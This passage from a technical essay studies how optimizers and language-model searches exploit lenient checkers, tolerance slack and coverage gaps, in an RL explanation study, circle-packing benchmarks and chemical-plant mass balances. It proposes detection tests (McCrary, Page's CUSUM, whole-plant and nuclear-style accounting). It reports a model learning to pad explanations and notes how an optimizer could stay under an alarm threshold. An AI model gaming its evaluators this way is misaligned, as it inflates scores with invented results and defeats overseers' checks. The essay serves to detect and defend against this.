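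There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find, for each one, the smallest sets of features that determine the decision whatever values the other features take. The true score, which runs up to 1, combines precision (how many of the cited features belong to such a set) with recall (how much of one complete set the explanation cites). The program deducts points if the explanation is too long or states the wrong decision.

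Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded the exact checker in seven ways and trained the same model against each version. The model was a compressed copy of Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, and training changed only an add-on with 7.34 million parameters. The model had already been trained on example explanations. At each of 150 steps it wrote eight explanations of up to 220 tokens at a sampling temperature of 0.8, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the size of each gradient was capped at 1.0 to keep the updates stable. The exact checker also scored every explanation, but its scores affected training only in the control runs.

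The table gives true scores on 96 test cases from four gates that the model never trained on. The score before this training was 0.731. Where two figures appear, they come from two runs with different random seeds. The average bias, measured separately on a set of prepared explanations, is positive if the checker scores them too high.

| Checker used in training | Average bias | True score after training |
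|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: tests whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision, and ignores extra ones | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only: ignores extra features | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: ignores the reasons | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Random misreading of 5% of features | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Random misreading of 15% | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random misreading of 30% | −0.117 | 0.641 |
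| Coarse categories: can't tell similar features apart | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules: one rule missing | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency checker comes closest to a tolerance, because it does not penalize padding. The model learned to pad without being told to. In the two runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. At the end of the first run, the test explanations averaged 0.940 on the sufficiency checker, while their true score had fallen to 0.667. Some early explanations plausibly happened to cite more features, scored higher and so became more common over many rounds of selection.

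The checker with coarse categories also scored explanations slightly too high on average, but it mostly ranked them correctly and did little damage. The outcome-only checker soon gave every explanation full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

The table shows that random error can also do damage. At 15% misreading, the true scores were about as low as with the sufficiency checker, though with ten features that rate corrupts about 80% of explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure the damage relative to how often each checker prefers the worse of two explanations, adjusted for the share of steps that taught the model anything. By that measure, checkers that score too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that score too low.

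When they repeated the experiment with different software, the result went in the same direction, but its size was uncertain, with a ratio of 3.2 (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5). The sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. In the two repeat runs that matched the original add-on most closely, the checker lowered the score by 0.083 and 0.093, while 15% random misreading lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012. The repeats therefore support the distinction between random error and leniency better than the original table does, although all the models were small and none of them proposed a physical design.

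### Three tests for drift

An engineer with a record of proposals can look for drift in three ways, each of which has innocent explanations.

The simplest test is to average the signed residuals of the winning plans. In the model above, the winners of 1,000-plan searches have an average residual of +0.41 t/day, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 t/day. The average over twenty independent searches would therefore be about four standard errors above zero. If the direction that raises the score varies from plan to plan, the engineer should count a residual as positive when it raises the score, because opposite drifts may otherwise cancel out.

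A nonzero average may only mean that the simulator is biased. BioSTEAM's nitrogen liquefier, for example, created about half a percent of extra nitrogen without any search. Comparing the winners with all the plans drafted, including the rejected ones, removes a bias that every plan shares, but not one that mainly affects good designs, which might happen if large recycle streams both raise the yield and leave positive residuals. Even if the drift is real, it may be entirely due to luck.

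A pile-up just inside the limit is more specific. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a test for the equivalent problem in economics, where people who know the cutoff for a benefit may adjust their figures to qualify. The test draws a fine histogram in which no bar straddles the cutoff, smooths each side separately, and estimates

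θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻,

where f⁺ and f⁻ are the densities just above and just below the cutoff. Without manipulation θ should be near zero. McCrary found no jump at 50% in popular elections to the US House of Representatives, but strong evidence of one in votes on bills inside the House, where members can coordinate.

For the plant, the cutoff is +1 t/day, and θ is negative when residuals pile up just below it. The test needs the residuals of rejected plans as well as accepted ones, because accepted plans have no residuals above the cutoff. With both, it can partly separate luck from steering. If the residuals are random, their density across all drafted plans is smooth at +1 t/day, even though the selected plans cluster below it. A jump in the density there means that something in the process responds to the limit. The cause may be an optimizer that learned from rejections, or a recycle solver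 set to stop as soon as its error falls below 1%.

The absence of a significant jump doesn't rule out steering. McCrary's test can miss adjustments that go in both directions, and it may fail to detect a large jump in a small sample. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests on data from 36 published studies, and in over 44% of them the data couldn't rule out a 50% upward jump in density at the cutoff.

The method already given for estimating the incentive, comparing the best scores at two tolerances, can also test for drift. In the random model with 1,000 plans, halving the tolerance to 0.5 t/day lowers the winner's score by about $510 a day. The shadow-price argument gives almost the same figure, $500, for an optimizer that always reaches the edge of the tolerance, although nothing steers the residuals in the random model. Only about $290 of the drop is invented product. The other $220 is real profit,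 lost because fewer plans pass and the best of a smaller group tends to be worse. Drafting more plans at the tighter tolerance until as many pass as before removes this second effect. But a tighter tolerance may also lower the score by rejecting good plans whose calculations converge poorly, which is unrelated to exploits.

None of the three tests can reveal intent, because they use only residuals and scores. A model that planned the violation and an evolutionary search that kept whatever passed could leave identical records. Telling them apart would take evidence of how the proposals arose, such as search logs or the model's working notes. Rejecting a plan doesn't require that evidence, because the plant can't sell the missing tonne in either case.

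## What searches did with a known tolerance: packing 26 circles

Drift is hard to measure in a plant because nobody knows what the best plan without an imbalance would score. Most of that difficulty goes away in a geometric puzzle, such as placing 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A program can check any solution with exact arithmetic, several groups have published their scores under a known tolerance, and a few lines of algebra show how much that tolerance can add to a score.

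The puzzle became a common test for AI search after Google DeepMind used it for AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an evaluator scores each version. AlphaEvolve's checker allowed no overlap, and its best sum was 2.63586276. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of the system, allows errors of up to 0.000001. Two later systems, ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve, used the same tolerance.

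### What a millionth of slack is worth

According to *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), two circles can overlap by up to the tolerance τ, which is one millionth, and any circle can extend past a wall by the same amount.

If the centres stay where they are, each radius can grow by half a millionth before two touching circles overlap by a whole one. Over 26 circles that adds 13 millionths to the sum. Moving the centres adds a little more. Take any packing that the checker accepts and shave τ/2 off every radius. The overlaps disappear, and no circle extends more than τ/2 past a wall, so the result is an exact packing of a square with sides of length 1 + τ. The largest possible sum in that square is (1 + τ)S, where S is the largest exact sum in the original square. Putting back the shaved radius gives

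best accepted sum = (1 + τ)S + 13τ.

The slack is therefore worth (13 + S)τ, or about 15.6 millionths. The shadow price in the sensitivity formula is about 15.6, and the formula is exact here.

The overlap that a tolerance permits depends on how the checker writes the constraint. Some programs compare squared distances to avoid square roots. The average radius in the best packings is about 0.1. For two circles of that size, a tolerance of one millionth in the squared comparison permits an overlap of about 2.5 millionths.

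### An exact packing to compare with

*A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) provides a packing with no violation. The file lists each circle's centre and radius to 50 decimal places. A program treats every decimal as an exact fraction and checks 429 inequalities in integer arithmetic, 104 for the walls and 325 for the pairs of circles. The radii add up to 2.635983084917607..., which agrees with the best entry in Packomania, an online table of packing records.

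This certified sum is only a lower bound, so S could be larger. Agarwal also proves that no exact packing can exceed 2.7169, but that limit is above the certified sum by about 5,000 times the value of the slack. A score just above the certified sum could in principle come from a better exact packing, so the score alone doesn't prove that any circles overlap.

The same is true when the excess is only a trillionth. Such near-ties may become more common as searches gain access to published solutions. *EVODUET* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web for useful documents while it evolves programs. Such a system could start from a known packing and change only the last few digits. A different arrangement is very unlikely to beat the certified one by just a trillionth, so a tiny violation would be the likelier explanation, though confirming it would still require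 the coordinates.

The estimates below assume that the certified packing is the best exact one. If a better one exists, the searches used less of the slack than estimated.

### ShinkaEvolve used almost none of it

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) ran the *ShinkaEvolve* search for 150 program evaluations. In each round, the system picks an earlier program, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, and a language model edits it. The evaluator then runs the new program and records its score. The best packing passed OpenEvolve's checker with a sum of radii of 2.635983099011548. This is 0.014 millionths above the certified sum, or about 0.09% of the increase that the checker's tolerance allowed.

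Lange and colleagues made the packing exact by reducing every radius by 0.01 millionths, so no two circles can have overlapped by more than 0.02 millionths. At least one violation must have been 0.0009 millionths or more, because smaller ones could not have produced the score. By this second estimate, the largest violation was between 0.09% and 2% of what the checker permitted.

Wang and colleagues give ShinkaEvolve's tolerance as one ten-millionth, but Lange and colleagues say their main run used OpenEvolve's script with a tolerance of one millionth. The shares would be ten times as large with the smaller figure.

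Lange and colleagues also ran a separate search with AlphaEvolve's exact checker. It reached 2.63597770931127, 5.39 millionths below the score of the run with slack. About 95% of that difference comes from a better arrangement of the circles, because the packing from the run with slack still scores 5.13 millionths higher after the repair removes its overlaps. Comparing the two scores, as suggested earlier for the plant, would therefore overestimate how much the overlaps added.

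The exact search also needed more evaluations. Lange and colleagues conclude that searching under a relaxed checker and repairing the result afterwards can be useful. Their conclusion is reasonable, but each kind of search was run only once, so we can't tell how much of the difference was luck.

### The solver inside the program

The winning program arranges the circles in a pattern and passes them to SLSQP, a standard solver for constrained problems. It then tries 250 times to improve the result, each time moving a few circles or rotating a ring of them and running SLSQP again. The program requires the distance between two centres to be at least the sum of the two radii. It doesn't use the checker's tolerance, so any remaining overlap is an error that SLSQP left when it stopped.

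The solver's accuracy setting appears to limit that error. *Scipy optimize SLSQP*, a question-and-answer page about the solver, quotes the line of code that decides when to stop. Either the objective or the variables must have almost stopped changing, and a third quantity, apparently the sum of all the constraint violations, must be below the accuracy setting. ShinkaEvolve's program sets the accuracy to one millionth for the 250 attempts and one billionth for a final polish.

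This limits the possible gain, because subtracting each violation from the radius of one of the circles involved repairs the packing. Violations that total one millionth therefore can't add more than one millionth to the sum of the radii. An SLSQP run that converged normally at the looser setting could gain at most about 6% of the slack's value. The solver's accuracy is enough to explain why the search used so little of the slack.

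This doesn't explain why the remaining error raised the score. By the same repair argument, the violations in the final packing must total at least 0.014 millionths, which is 14 times the limit for the final polish. The program's last step may explain why. It keeps the polished packing only if the sum of the radii is higher, and it never compares the overlaps. Removing an overlap tends to lower the sum, so the program can reject a polished packing that is more accurate than the unpolished one. The polish may also have stopped before it converged. In either case, the program chooses among hundreds of slightly inaccurate results by score alone, so it tends to keep errors that add to the radii.

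### A search that used a sixth of the slack

For ThetaEvolve, Wang and colleagues used a single language model with eight billion parameters. They ran the search both with the model fixed and with reinforcement learning updating it during the search. The reward was the sum of the radii for a valid packing and a small penalty for an invalid one. Each step produced 512 new programs, so 65 steps produced about 33,000.

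The table compares the published scores with the certified sum. The figures for Wang and colleagues are the best of three runs and are less precise because their published scores have only seven decimal places.

| Search | Checker's slack | Sum of radii | Difference from certified sum, in millionths | Share of the slack's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues, as found | one millionth | 2.635983099 | +0.014 | 0.09% |
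| The same packing, repaired | none | 2.635982839 | −0.25 | none |
| Lange and colleagues, exact run | none | 2.635977709 | −5.38 | none |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed model, 65 steps | one millionth | 2.6359831 | about 0 | under 0.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed model, 100 steps | one millionth | 2.6359834 | +0.3 | about 2% |
| Wang and colleagues, trained model, 65 steps | one millionth | 2.6359857 | +2.6 | about 17% |

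The best run with training gained about a sixth of what the slack could add to the score, far more than any other run. Adding exactly 10⁻⁷ to every radius in the certified packing would give 2.63598568, which rounds to the published score. A program that added this round number to every radius would produce that result, but a solver that stopped early might too, and we can't tell from the score which happened.

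Only one of the three trained runs stands out, so this result doesn't show that training teaches a model to exploit the tolerance. The three runs averaged 2.6359840, which means that the other two averaged within about 0.2 millionths of the certified sum. A gain of 2.6 millionths on a reward of 2.6 is also a weak training signal, although the system's database ranks programs by score and can preserve even a gain that small.

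To prevent cheating, Wang and colleagues kept the evaluator in a file that the evolving programs couldn't change. A program could still use the tolerance without changing the evaluator. They also treated packing with a tolerance as a separate task from exact packing, and shrank the radii before claiming a record on the exact task.

Their exact record is 2.63598308, compared with 2.63598283 for ShinkaEvolve. The difference is 0.25 millionths, and repairing ShinkaEvolve's packing had lowered its score by 0.26 millionths. Wang and colleagues note that the two packings look alike, so much of the new record may come from a repair that lowered the score less. Both systems beat AlphaEvolve even without the slack. Their exact scores are about 120 millionths higher than AlphaEvolve's, nearly eight times what the slack could have added.

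None of these searches came close to using the full tolerance, but a small change to the code could make one do so. *SpecEvo* (2026), another system that evolves programs, includes written guidance for a related task with 21 circles in a rectangle. One instruction is to keep the centres of two circles at least as far apart as the sum of the radii "minus the tolerance, as the validator requires". This may not be intended to exploit the tolerance, since most of the other items on the list concern crashes, time limits and badly formatted output. But when a solver is given this constraint, the tolerance becomes part of the available space, and the best solution uses all of it.

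### Three safeguards

The developers of conventional solvers know the problem too. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) write that nonlinear solvers can "show a tendency to exploit feasibility tolerances to improve the objective value". They offer this as a reason for caution and don't measure how often it happens. Two of the paper's five authors work for the company that makes one of the solvers, so the remark probably reflects experience, but recorded violations would be stronger evidence.

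They were concerned because some of their new records were only about as large as the usual tolerance of one millionth. They took three precautions:

1. They lowered the solver's tolerance to 0.01 millionths.
2. They tightened the constraints, so that a solution could violate the tightened version by the full tolerance and still satisfy the original.
3. They adjusted the finished solution in high-precision arithmetic until it passed a check with no tolerance.

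The second step removes the incentive, because the solver can use its whole tolerance without creating an overlap. It also lowers the score slightly, since an accurate solution now leaves small gaps between the circles. For 26 circles, a margin of 0.01 millionths on every gap would lower it by about 0.16 millionths.

The third step can recover most of that. For circles in a square or rectangle, Berthold and colleagues keep the centres fixed and increase all the radii by the largest equal amount that causes no overlap. They then enlarge the circles one at a time, from smallest to largest, as far as the remaining room allows. They leave a safety margin of 10⁻¹⁵ for rounding. They point out that the final check uses ordinary double-precision numbers, so passing it isn't a proof like Agarwal's.

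These precautions matter most when the competing solutions are nearly equal. For 32 circles in a square, by contrast, Berthold and colleagues raised the best published sum from 2.93794 to 2.93957. A slack of one millionth would add about 19 millionths to the sum. The improvement is more than 80 times as large, so no plausible use of the tolerance could account for it.

### From circles to plants

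The circle results show that an optimizer can have an incentive to use a tolerance and still leave most of it unused. But the incentive was tiny, because using all the slack would have added only about 0.0006% to the score, while the 1% tolerance in the running example is worth about 1.4% of the plant's sales. Most searches also had much more to gain from a better arrangement of the circles. For example, the three 100-step runs with the fixed model averaged 29 millionths below the certified sum, nearly twice what the slack could have added. By contrast, the plant's best designs may differ by less than its tolerance is worth.

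Solver accuracy, which kept ShinkaEvolve's violations small, would also protect the plant checker less. The plant checker's tolerance, as a fraction of the feed, is 10,000 times the circle checker's slack as a fraction of the square's side, but plant simulators are much less accurate than SLSQP was here. For example, BioSTEAM's default limit for a recycle flow is as large as the plant checker's whole tolerance.

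A plant's figures are also harder to repair than a packing. Shrinking a circle never creates a new overlap, so a slightly invalid packing always has a valid one close by, and it is easy to calculate how much the circles must shrink to reach it. Removing 0.8 t/day of invented product from a plant's figures closes the total balance, but it may throw off the balance of a single element or change a recycle stream that the rest of the design depends on.

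## How small permitted errors add up across a plant

The checker in the running example tests a single balance around three flows. A checker can also test each unit of a plant, such as a column, pump or heat exchanger, with its own small tolerance. *Software Use in Process Design* warns that a tolerance of 0.1%, which it considers reasonable for one heat exchanger, can lead to a total mass error of 3% or more in a simulated refinery with 6 distillation columns, 15 pumps and 14 heat exchangers. The chapter doesn't show the calculation. Errors of 0.1% per unit would add up to that much only if nearly all of them had the same sign, or if a recycle stream amplified them.

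### Thirty-five errors of 0.1%

Suppose the 35 units stand in a line and the whole flow passes through each of them. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1%, the variances add up, and the total has a standard deviation of

0.1% × √35 ≈ 0.59%.

A total of 3% would then be five standard deviations from zero, which almost never happens by chance. If every unit instead gains 0.1%, the total is 35 × 0.1% = 3.5%, or slightly more with compounding.

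Selecting plans by score pushes their errors toward the second case, because plans with more positive errors list more product. Even luck has a noticeable effect, as the third row of the table shows.

| Errors in the 35 units | Total error |
|---|---|
| Independent, spread evenly between −0.1% and +0.1% | standard deviation 0.34% |
| Independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1% | standard deviation 0.59% |
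| Spread evenly as in the first row, in the plan with the highest total out of 1,000 | about +1.1% |
| All at +0.1% | +3.5% |

In the third row, the average error per unit is about 0.03%, a third of the tolerance, so an engineer checking the units one at a time would see nothing odd. If an optimizer can vary the errors, moving to the last row would improve its objective further.

An error budget that assumes independence therefore fails. Suppose an engineer wants to keep the total error across 35 units within 1% of the feed. If the errors are independent, and the engineer allows a margin of two standard deviations, each unit's error can have a standard deviation of 0.085%. If the errors can all go in the same direction, no unit's error can exceed 1%/35, or about 0.029%.

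Errors can also fall in the same direction without any selection, for example when every unit uses the same faulty property model. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of errors raises the standard deviation of the total from 0.59% to 1.24%. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, insist on estimating random and systematic errors separately because the two kinds propagate differently through a sum.

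The count of 35 may be too low. According to *Software Use in Process Design*, many simulators draw a distillation column as one object, although it contains a reboiler, a condenser, pumps and sometimes further columns. To reduce accumulated error, the chapter recommends starting with loose convergence limits and tightening them once the simulation has converged, until it can't converge under a tighter limit. This shrinks the errors in sound plans, so a checker can use tighter tolerances without rejecting more of those plans.

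### Why a recycle loop amplifies an error

One faulty unit can do as much damage as 35 if the same material passes through it many times. Take a plant with 100 t/day of fresh feed and a single unit that gains 0.1% per pass. A fraction R of what leaves the unit returns to its inlet, and the rest leaves the plant. Let x be the flow into the unit. It consists of the fresh feed and the recycled part of the unit's output:

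x = 100 + 1.001·R·x, so x = 100 / (1 − 1.001R).

The plant delivers the fraction of the output that doesn't return:

outflow = 100(1 − R)(1.001) / (1 − 1.001R).

| Share recycled | Flow through the unit, t/day | Plant delivers, t/day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100.1 |
| 90% | 1,009 | 101.0 |
| 95% | 2,039 | 102.0 |
| 99% | 11,099 | 111.1 |

The error is amplified mainly because the tolerance is 0.1% of the unit's own flow, which is about 20 times the fresh feed when 95% of the material is recycled. The unit can therefore create about 2 t/day, or 2% of the feed, and stay within tolerance. At 99% recycling, the material makes about 100 passes on average, which would give 10 t/day, or 10% of the feed. The remaining 1.1 t/day arises because the created material is also recycled, and the unit adds to it on each pass. When slightly more than 99.9% is recycled, the unit creates material faster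 than the plant removes it, and no steady state exists.

The effect is slightly asymmetric. With 99% recycled, a unit that loses 0.1% per pass reduces the plant's output to 90.9 t/day, a shortfall of 9.1 t/day, while a unit that gains 0.1% produces a surplus of 11.1 t/day.

An optimizer can therefore also increase the violation by raising the recycle fraction, R, while leaving the unit's error at 0.1%. At $1,000 per tonne, raising R from 95% to 99% adds about $9,000 a day in sales of product that doesn't exist. The cost of pumping and heating the larger flow offsets this gain only if the score includes it. Stating each unit's tolerance in tonnes per day, as a share of the fresh feed, removes the amplification.

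### A balance around the whole plant

Another remedy is to draw one boundary around the plant and compare only what crosses it. Every internal stream leaves one unit and enters another, so adding the unit balances cancels the internal streams and leaves the plant's outflow minus its inflow. The residual of the whole plant is therefore the sum of the unit residuals in tonnes per day, plus any mismatch between the figures at the two ends of an internal stream. No unit's residual includes these mismatches. An unfinished recycle calculation leaves one, and *Software Use in Process Design* reports others where a simulator passes data between a column's internal model and the main flowsheet.

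With a tolerance of 1 t/day, the whole-plant balance rejects the line of 35 units (+3.5 t/day) and both recycle cases (+2.0 and +11.1 t/day). It starts to reject the recycle plant when the flow through the unit exceeds 1,000 t/day, which happens when about 90% is recycled. The units can add at most 1 t/day in total, however many there are, so the tolerance is again worth about $1,000 a day.

The whole-plant check also rejects some sound plans, because their small errors add up too. If each of the 35 units has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1%, a whole-plant tolerance of 1% rejects about 9% of sound plans.

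A failed whole-plant balance also doesn't show where the error is, and finding it can be hard even with detailed rules. Schweidtmann planted 19 faults that the rules were written to detect, one at a time, in the files of the ammonia design. All 19 triggered the intended rule, but the finding pointed to the edited file in only 12 cases and to the edited line in 10. Someone also has to be able to repair the plan. *Context is all you need* (2026), which describes AI agents that design flowsheets, reports that good estimates of the recycle streams from one agent let the simulations converge reliably. But the agent that ran the simulator couldn't handle plans whose mass balance didn't close. According to the paper, better prompts and coordination between the agents should fix this.

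The whole-plant balance can miss errors that cancel each other out. If the reactor creates 5 t/day of mass and a separator destroys 5 t/day, the sum is zero. Balances around each unit would detect both errors, provided that each exceeds the unit's tolerance, so a checker needs both unit and whole-plant balances.

The other error that can go undetected is a trade of one component for another. Suppose the plan lists 75.2 t/day of product and 24.8 t/day of by-product, when the real reactor would make 70.2 and 29.8. The plan gains $5,000 a day, more than six times what the +0.8 t/day plan gained. Total mass is still exact, so unit balances on total mass don't help either. Element balances help if the two substances differ in composition, but not if they are isomers, which contain the same atoms in different arrangements.

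Some models make this error likely. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026) describes a neural network that learns a reactor's behaviour from data and doesn't conserve the mass of individual species. To use it for economic optimization, the modellers calculate the volume flowing out of the reactor from a mass balance around the whole flowsheet:

Q = (mass fed per hour) / (mass that leaves the plant per unit of reactor outflow).

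The network supplies the concentrations in the denominator. If it predicts too much of a valuable species and too little of a cheap one, Q adjusts and total mass still balances. A whole-plant mass check would give a residual of zero at every operating point, because the modellers already used that equation to calculate Q. A designer therefore needs other redundant checks, based on equations the modellers did not use to produce the figures.

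### Data reconciliation and gross errors

Tamhane and Mah adjust meter readings by weighted least squares, a method called data reconciliation. Suppose the three figures in the running example are meter readings with a standard error of 1% each. The residual of +0.8 t/day is then 0.63 times its standard error, so a test for gross errors would not flag it. The adjustment divides the residual in proportion to the variances of the readings, which are 1.00 for the feed, 0.504 for the product and 0.089 for the by-product. The feed rises by 0.502 t/day, the product falls by 0.253 t/day and the by-product falls by 0.045 t/day.

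The reconciled flows are 100.502, 70.747 and 29.755 t/day, and they balance exactly. The feed changes most because its meter has the largest error in tonnes.

This is a sensible estimate for meter readings, but it can hide an exploit in a proposal. If the feed is actually 100 t/day and the by-product is 29.8 t/day, only 70.2 t/day of product is possible. The reconciled plan still lists 0.547 t/day more, so it keeps $547 of the original $800 gain, and its residual is now zero. The procedure treats the feed as uncertain and in effect adds feed to account for the invented product. A checker that repairs proposals should hold the feed at its specified value and correct the figures that determine revenue.

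Reconciliation also relies on the gross-error test to catch bad readings first. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* warns that an undetected gross error can make the reconciled figures worse than the raw ones, because the adjustment spreads the error over good readings. The guide summarizes an early study by Mah, Stanley and Downing of a network with 32 nodes and 61 streams. Reconciliation reduced the total absolute error by 42% to 60%, depending on how many streams had meters. Their test for gross errors, based on the imbalance at each node, appeared effective for errors of 20% or more. That threshold is 200 times the tolerance of a refinery unit in the textbook example. Later methods may do better, but a test for large isolated errors isn't designed to find 35 small ones with the same sign.

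Both the adjustment and the test depend on redundancy. A measurement is redundant if the other measurements and the balances are enough to calculate it. Here the product reading is redundant, since feed minus by-product gives 70.2. Without a product meter, the product figure could only come from that subtraction, and the balance could not be used to check it. Greg Stanley and Associates distinguish this *spatial* redundancy, which comes from equations within one period, from *temporal* redundancy, which comes from repeated readings.

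### Errors that build up over time

Temporal redundancy matters when a proposal covers a schedule of many days. Tank levels change during the schedule, so each day's residual is the mass that leaves, plus the rise in stored mass, minus the mass that enters. A tolerance of 1 t/day allows a residual of +0.8 t/day on every day of a 30-day schedule, so the plan can ship or store 24 t more than enters the plant. If the daily errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.8 t, the standard deviation of their 30-day total would be only about 4.4 t.

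Adding up the residuals makes a small persistent shift visible. In an example from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the summed deviations from a target of 50 stay close to zero for seven samples. The process mean then rises, and by the fifteenth sample the sum has reached 70. But a plain plot of sums has no alarm limit, and testing the sum every day with an ordinary 5% threshold would produce too many false alarms.

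Page's test is a standard cumulative-sum test that solves this problem. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, give its formula for residuals measured in standard deviations. In tonnes, it is

Pₜ = max(0, Pₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k),

where rₜ is the residual on day t, and P starts at zero. Each day the test adds the new residual and subtracts an allowance k. If the total falls below zero, it returns to zero, so that a run of negative residuals can't offset a later surplus. The alarm sounds when P exceeds a limit h. The best k for detecting a given shift is half that shift.

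Suppose the plant's honest residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 t/day and the engineer wants to detect a shift of +0.5 t/day. She sets k = 0.25 and h = 2. In this invented series, the shift begins on day 5.

| Day | Residual, t/day | Residual − 0.25 | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.1 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.9 | +0.65 | 0.65 |
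| 6 | +0.4 | +0.15 | 0.80 |
| 7 | +0.7 | +0.45 | 1.25 |
| 8 | −0.1 | −0.35 | 0.90 |
| 9 | +0.8 | +0.55 | 1.45 |
| 10 | +0.6 | +0.35 | 1.80 |
| 11 | +0.7 | +0.45 | 2.25 (alarm) |

No single day exceeds the daily tolerance of 1 t, but P passes its limit on the seventh day of the shift. If the errors are normal and independent, this test gives a false alarm about once in 340 days and detects the shift after about 8 days on average. A test that checks each day separately would need a limit of about 1.38 t to have the same false-alarm rate, and would take about 25 days on average to detect the shift.

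An optimizer that learns the rule can avoid triggering the alarm. A steady residual of 0.25 t/day never raises P, so the test lowers the rate of undetected gain without reducing it to zero. If no alarm sounds, the residuals over any n days add up to at most 2 + 0.25n tonnes. For a 30-day schedule that is 9.5 t, compared with 30 t under the daily tolerance alone. Over a year it is 93 t, and a separate limit on the annual total can be tighter. A limit set at three standard deviations of the honest total would be about 29 t, if the honest errors are independent and unbiased.

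Page's test can also run over a sequence of winning proposals from one optimizer. A persistent rise in the sum is then evidence of drift, but the sum doesn't measure missing or surplus material, because the proposals are alternatives.

### How nuclear material accountancy does it

Nuclear facilities use the same mathematics to look for lost material. Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980), in *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems*, define the balance for a period as

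initial inventory + transfers in − transfers out − final inventory.

A positive value means that material is missing, so the sign is the reverse of the plant checker's. According to Burr and colleagues, the usual single-period test raises an alarm if the balance exceeds two to three times the standard deviation of its measurement error. This test works well for detecting a large sudden loss. To detect a small repeated loss, the accountants also test the sum of many balances.

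Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten simulated balances, each with a built-in loss of 25 g. In grams, the balances are: 47, 2, −109, 76, 2, 40, 62, −20, 34 and 18. Their sum is 152 g, with a standard deviation of 100 g. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a threshold of 165 g, so it misses the loss. A sequential test avoids this error by using an upper and a lower threshold and collecting more data while the sum is between them. The sum was still between them after ten balances, but after twelve it reached 271 g and crossed the upper threshold. The true loss by then was 300 g.

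Burr and colleagues suggest running two of Page's tests together, because nobody knows in advance whether a loss will be sudden or gradual. One test uses a large k and a small h to detect sudden losses, and the other uses a small k and a large h to detect gradual ones.

Adding up the balances of successive periods has an advantage similar to that of the whole-plant boundary, because errors in the intermediate inventories cancel. The final inventory of one period is the initial inventory of the next, so its measurement error enters the two balances with opposite signs, and only the errors in the first and last inventories remain in the sum. Calibration errors don't cancel. If one instrument reads slightly high in every period, its errors add together, as they did in the refinery. Smith and colleagues warn that ignoring this effect can grossly understate the uncertainty of the sum.

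The thresholds also depend on estimates from past data. Burr and colleagues consider three inspection periods with ten paired measurements in each, where the random and systematic errors are equally large. A threshold of 1.65 estimated standard deviations should give 5% false alarms, but with so little data, there is only a 38% chance that the true rate is 5% or lower. Raising that chance to 99% takes a threshold of 2.94 estimated standard deviations.

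These statistics describe measurement errors, so they offer little protection if someone alters the records. International inspectors therefore remeasure a sample of the items with their own instruments and compare the results with the operator's declarations. A checker that only adds up the flows listed in a proposal does the accounting but not the remeasurement. To remeasure, it would have to recalculate at least some of those flows itself.

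## Gaps in coverage: laws left out and laws checked only at sample points

A *coverage gap* is a physical requirement, or a region of the design, that the checker doesn't test. Recalculating the flows would not help with a law that the checker never applies. The gain from a tolerance is roughly its size times the shadow price, but a gap acts like a tolerance of unlimited size, so only the other constraints limit what an optimizer can gain from it.

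If the plant's product and by-product are isomers, a checker that tests only total mass and element balances would accept even a plan with 100 t/day of product and no by-product. That plan lists 29.8 t/day more product than the reactor can make and gains $29,800 a day, about 30 times what the 1 t/day tolerance is worth. All its residuals are zero, so neither a tighter tolerance nor the tests for drift would catch it.

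Gaps differ in what it takes to close them:

- **A missing law.** The checker doesn't test the requirement anywhere. Someone has to add a test.
- **A law tested only at sample points.** The design meets the requirement at those points and violates it somewhere else. The checker needs more points, or a bound that holds between them.
- **A test used outside its range of validity.** The checker applies the right law through an approximation that fails for this particular design. The remedy is a better calculation or a limit on the designs that the optimizer may propose.

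### Two streams of water

Two equal streams of water pass through a heat exchanger in opposite directions, under enough pressure to prevent boiling. In a proposed design, one stream cools from 90 to 30 °C and the other warms from 40 to 100 °C. Each temperature changes by 60 °C, so the heat lost equals the heat gained, as energy conservation requires.

The exchanger is still impossible. If C is a stream's heat-capacity flow (the heat needed per second to warm it by one degree), its entropy changes by C·ln(T_out/T_in), with temperatures in kelvin. For the two streams together, the change per unit of C is

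ln(303.15/363.15) + ln(373.15/313.15) ≈ −0.1806 + 0.1753 = −0.0053.

No heat enters from outside, so the second law requires this sum to be zero or more. The temperatures show the same problem, because the warmed stream leaves 10 °C hotter than anything that entered.

The next table shows what an optimizer could gain if its score rises with the heat recovered and the checker has no entropy test. Each stream has a heat-capacity flow of 1 kW/K.

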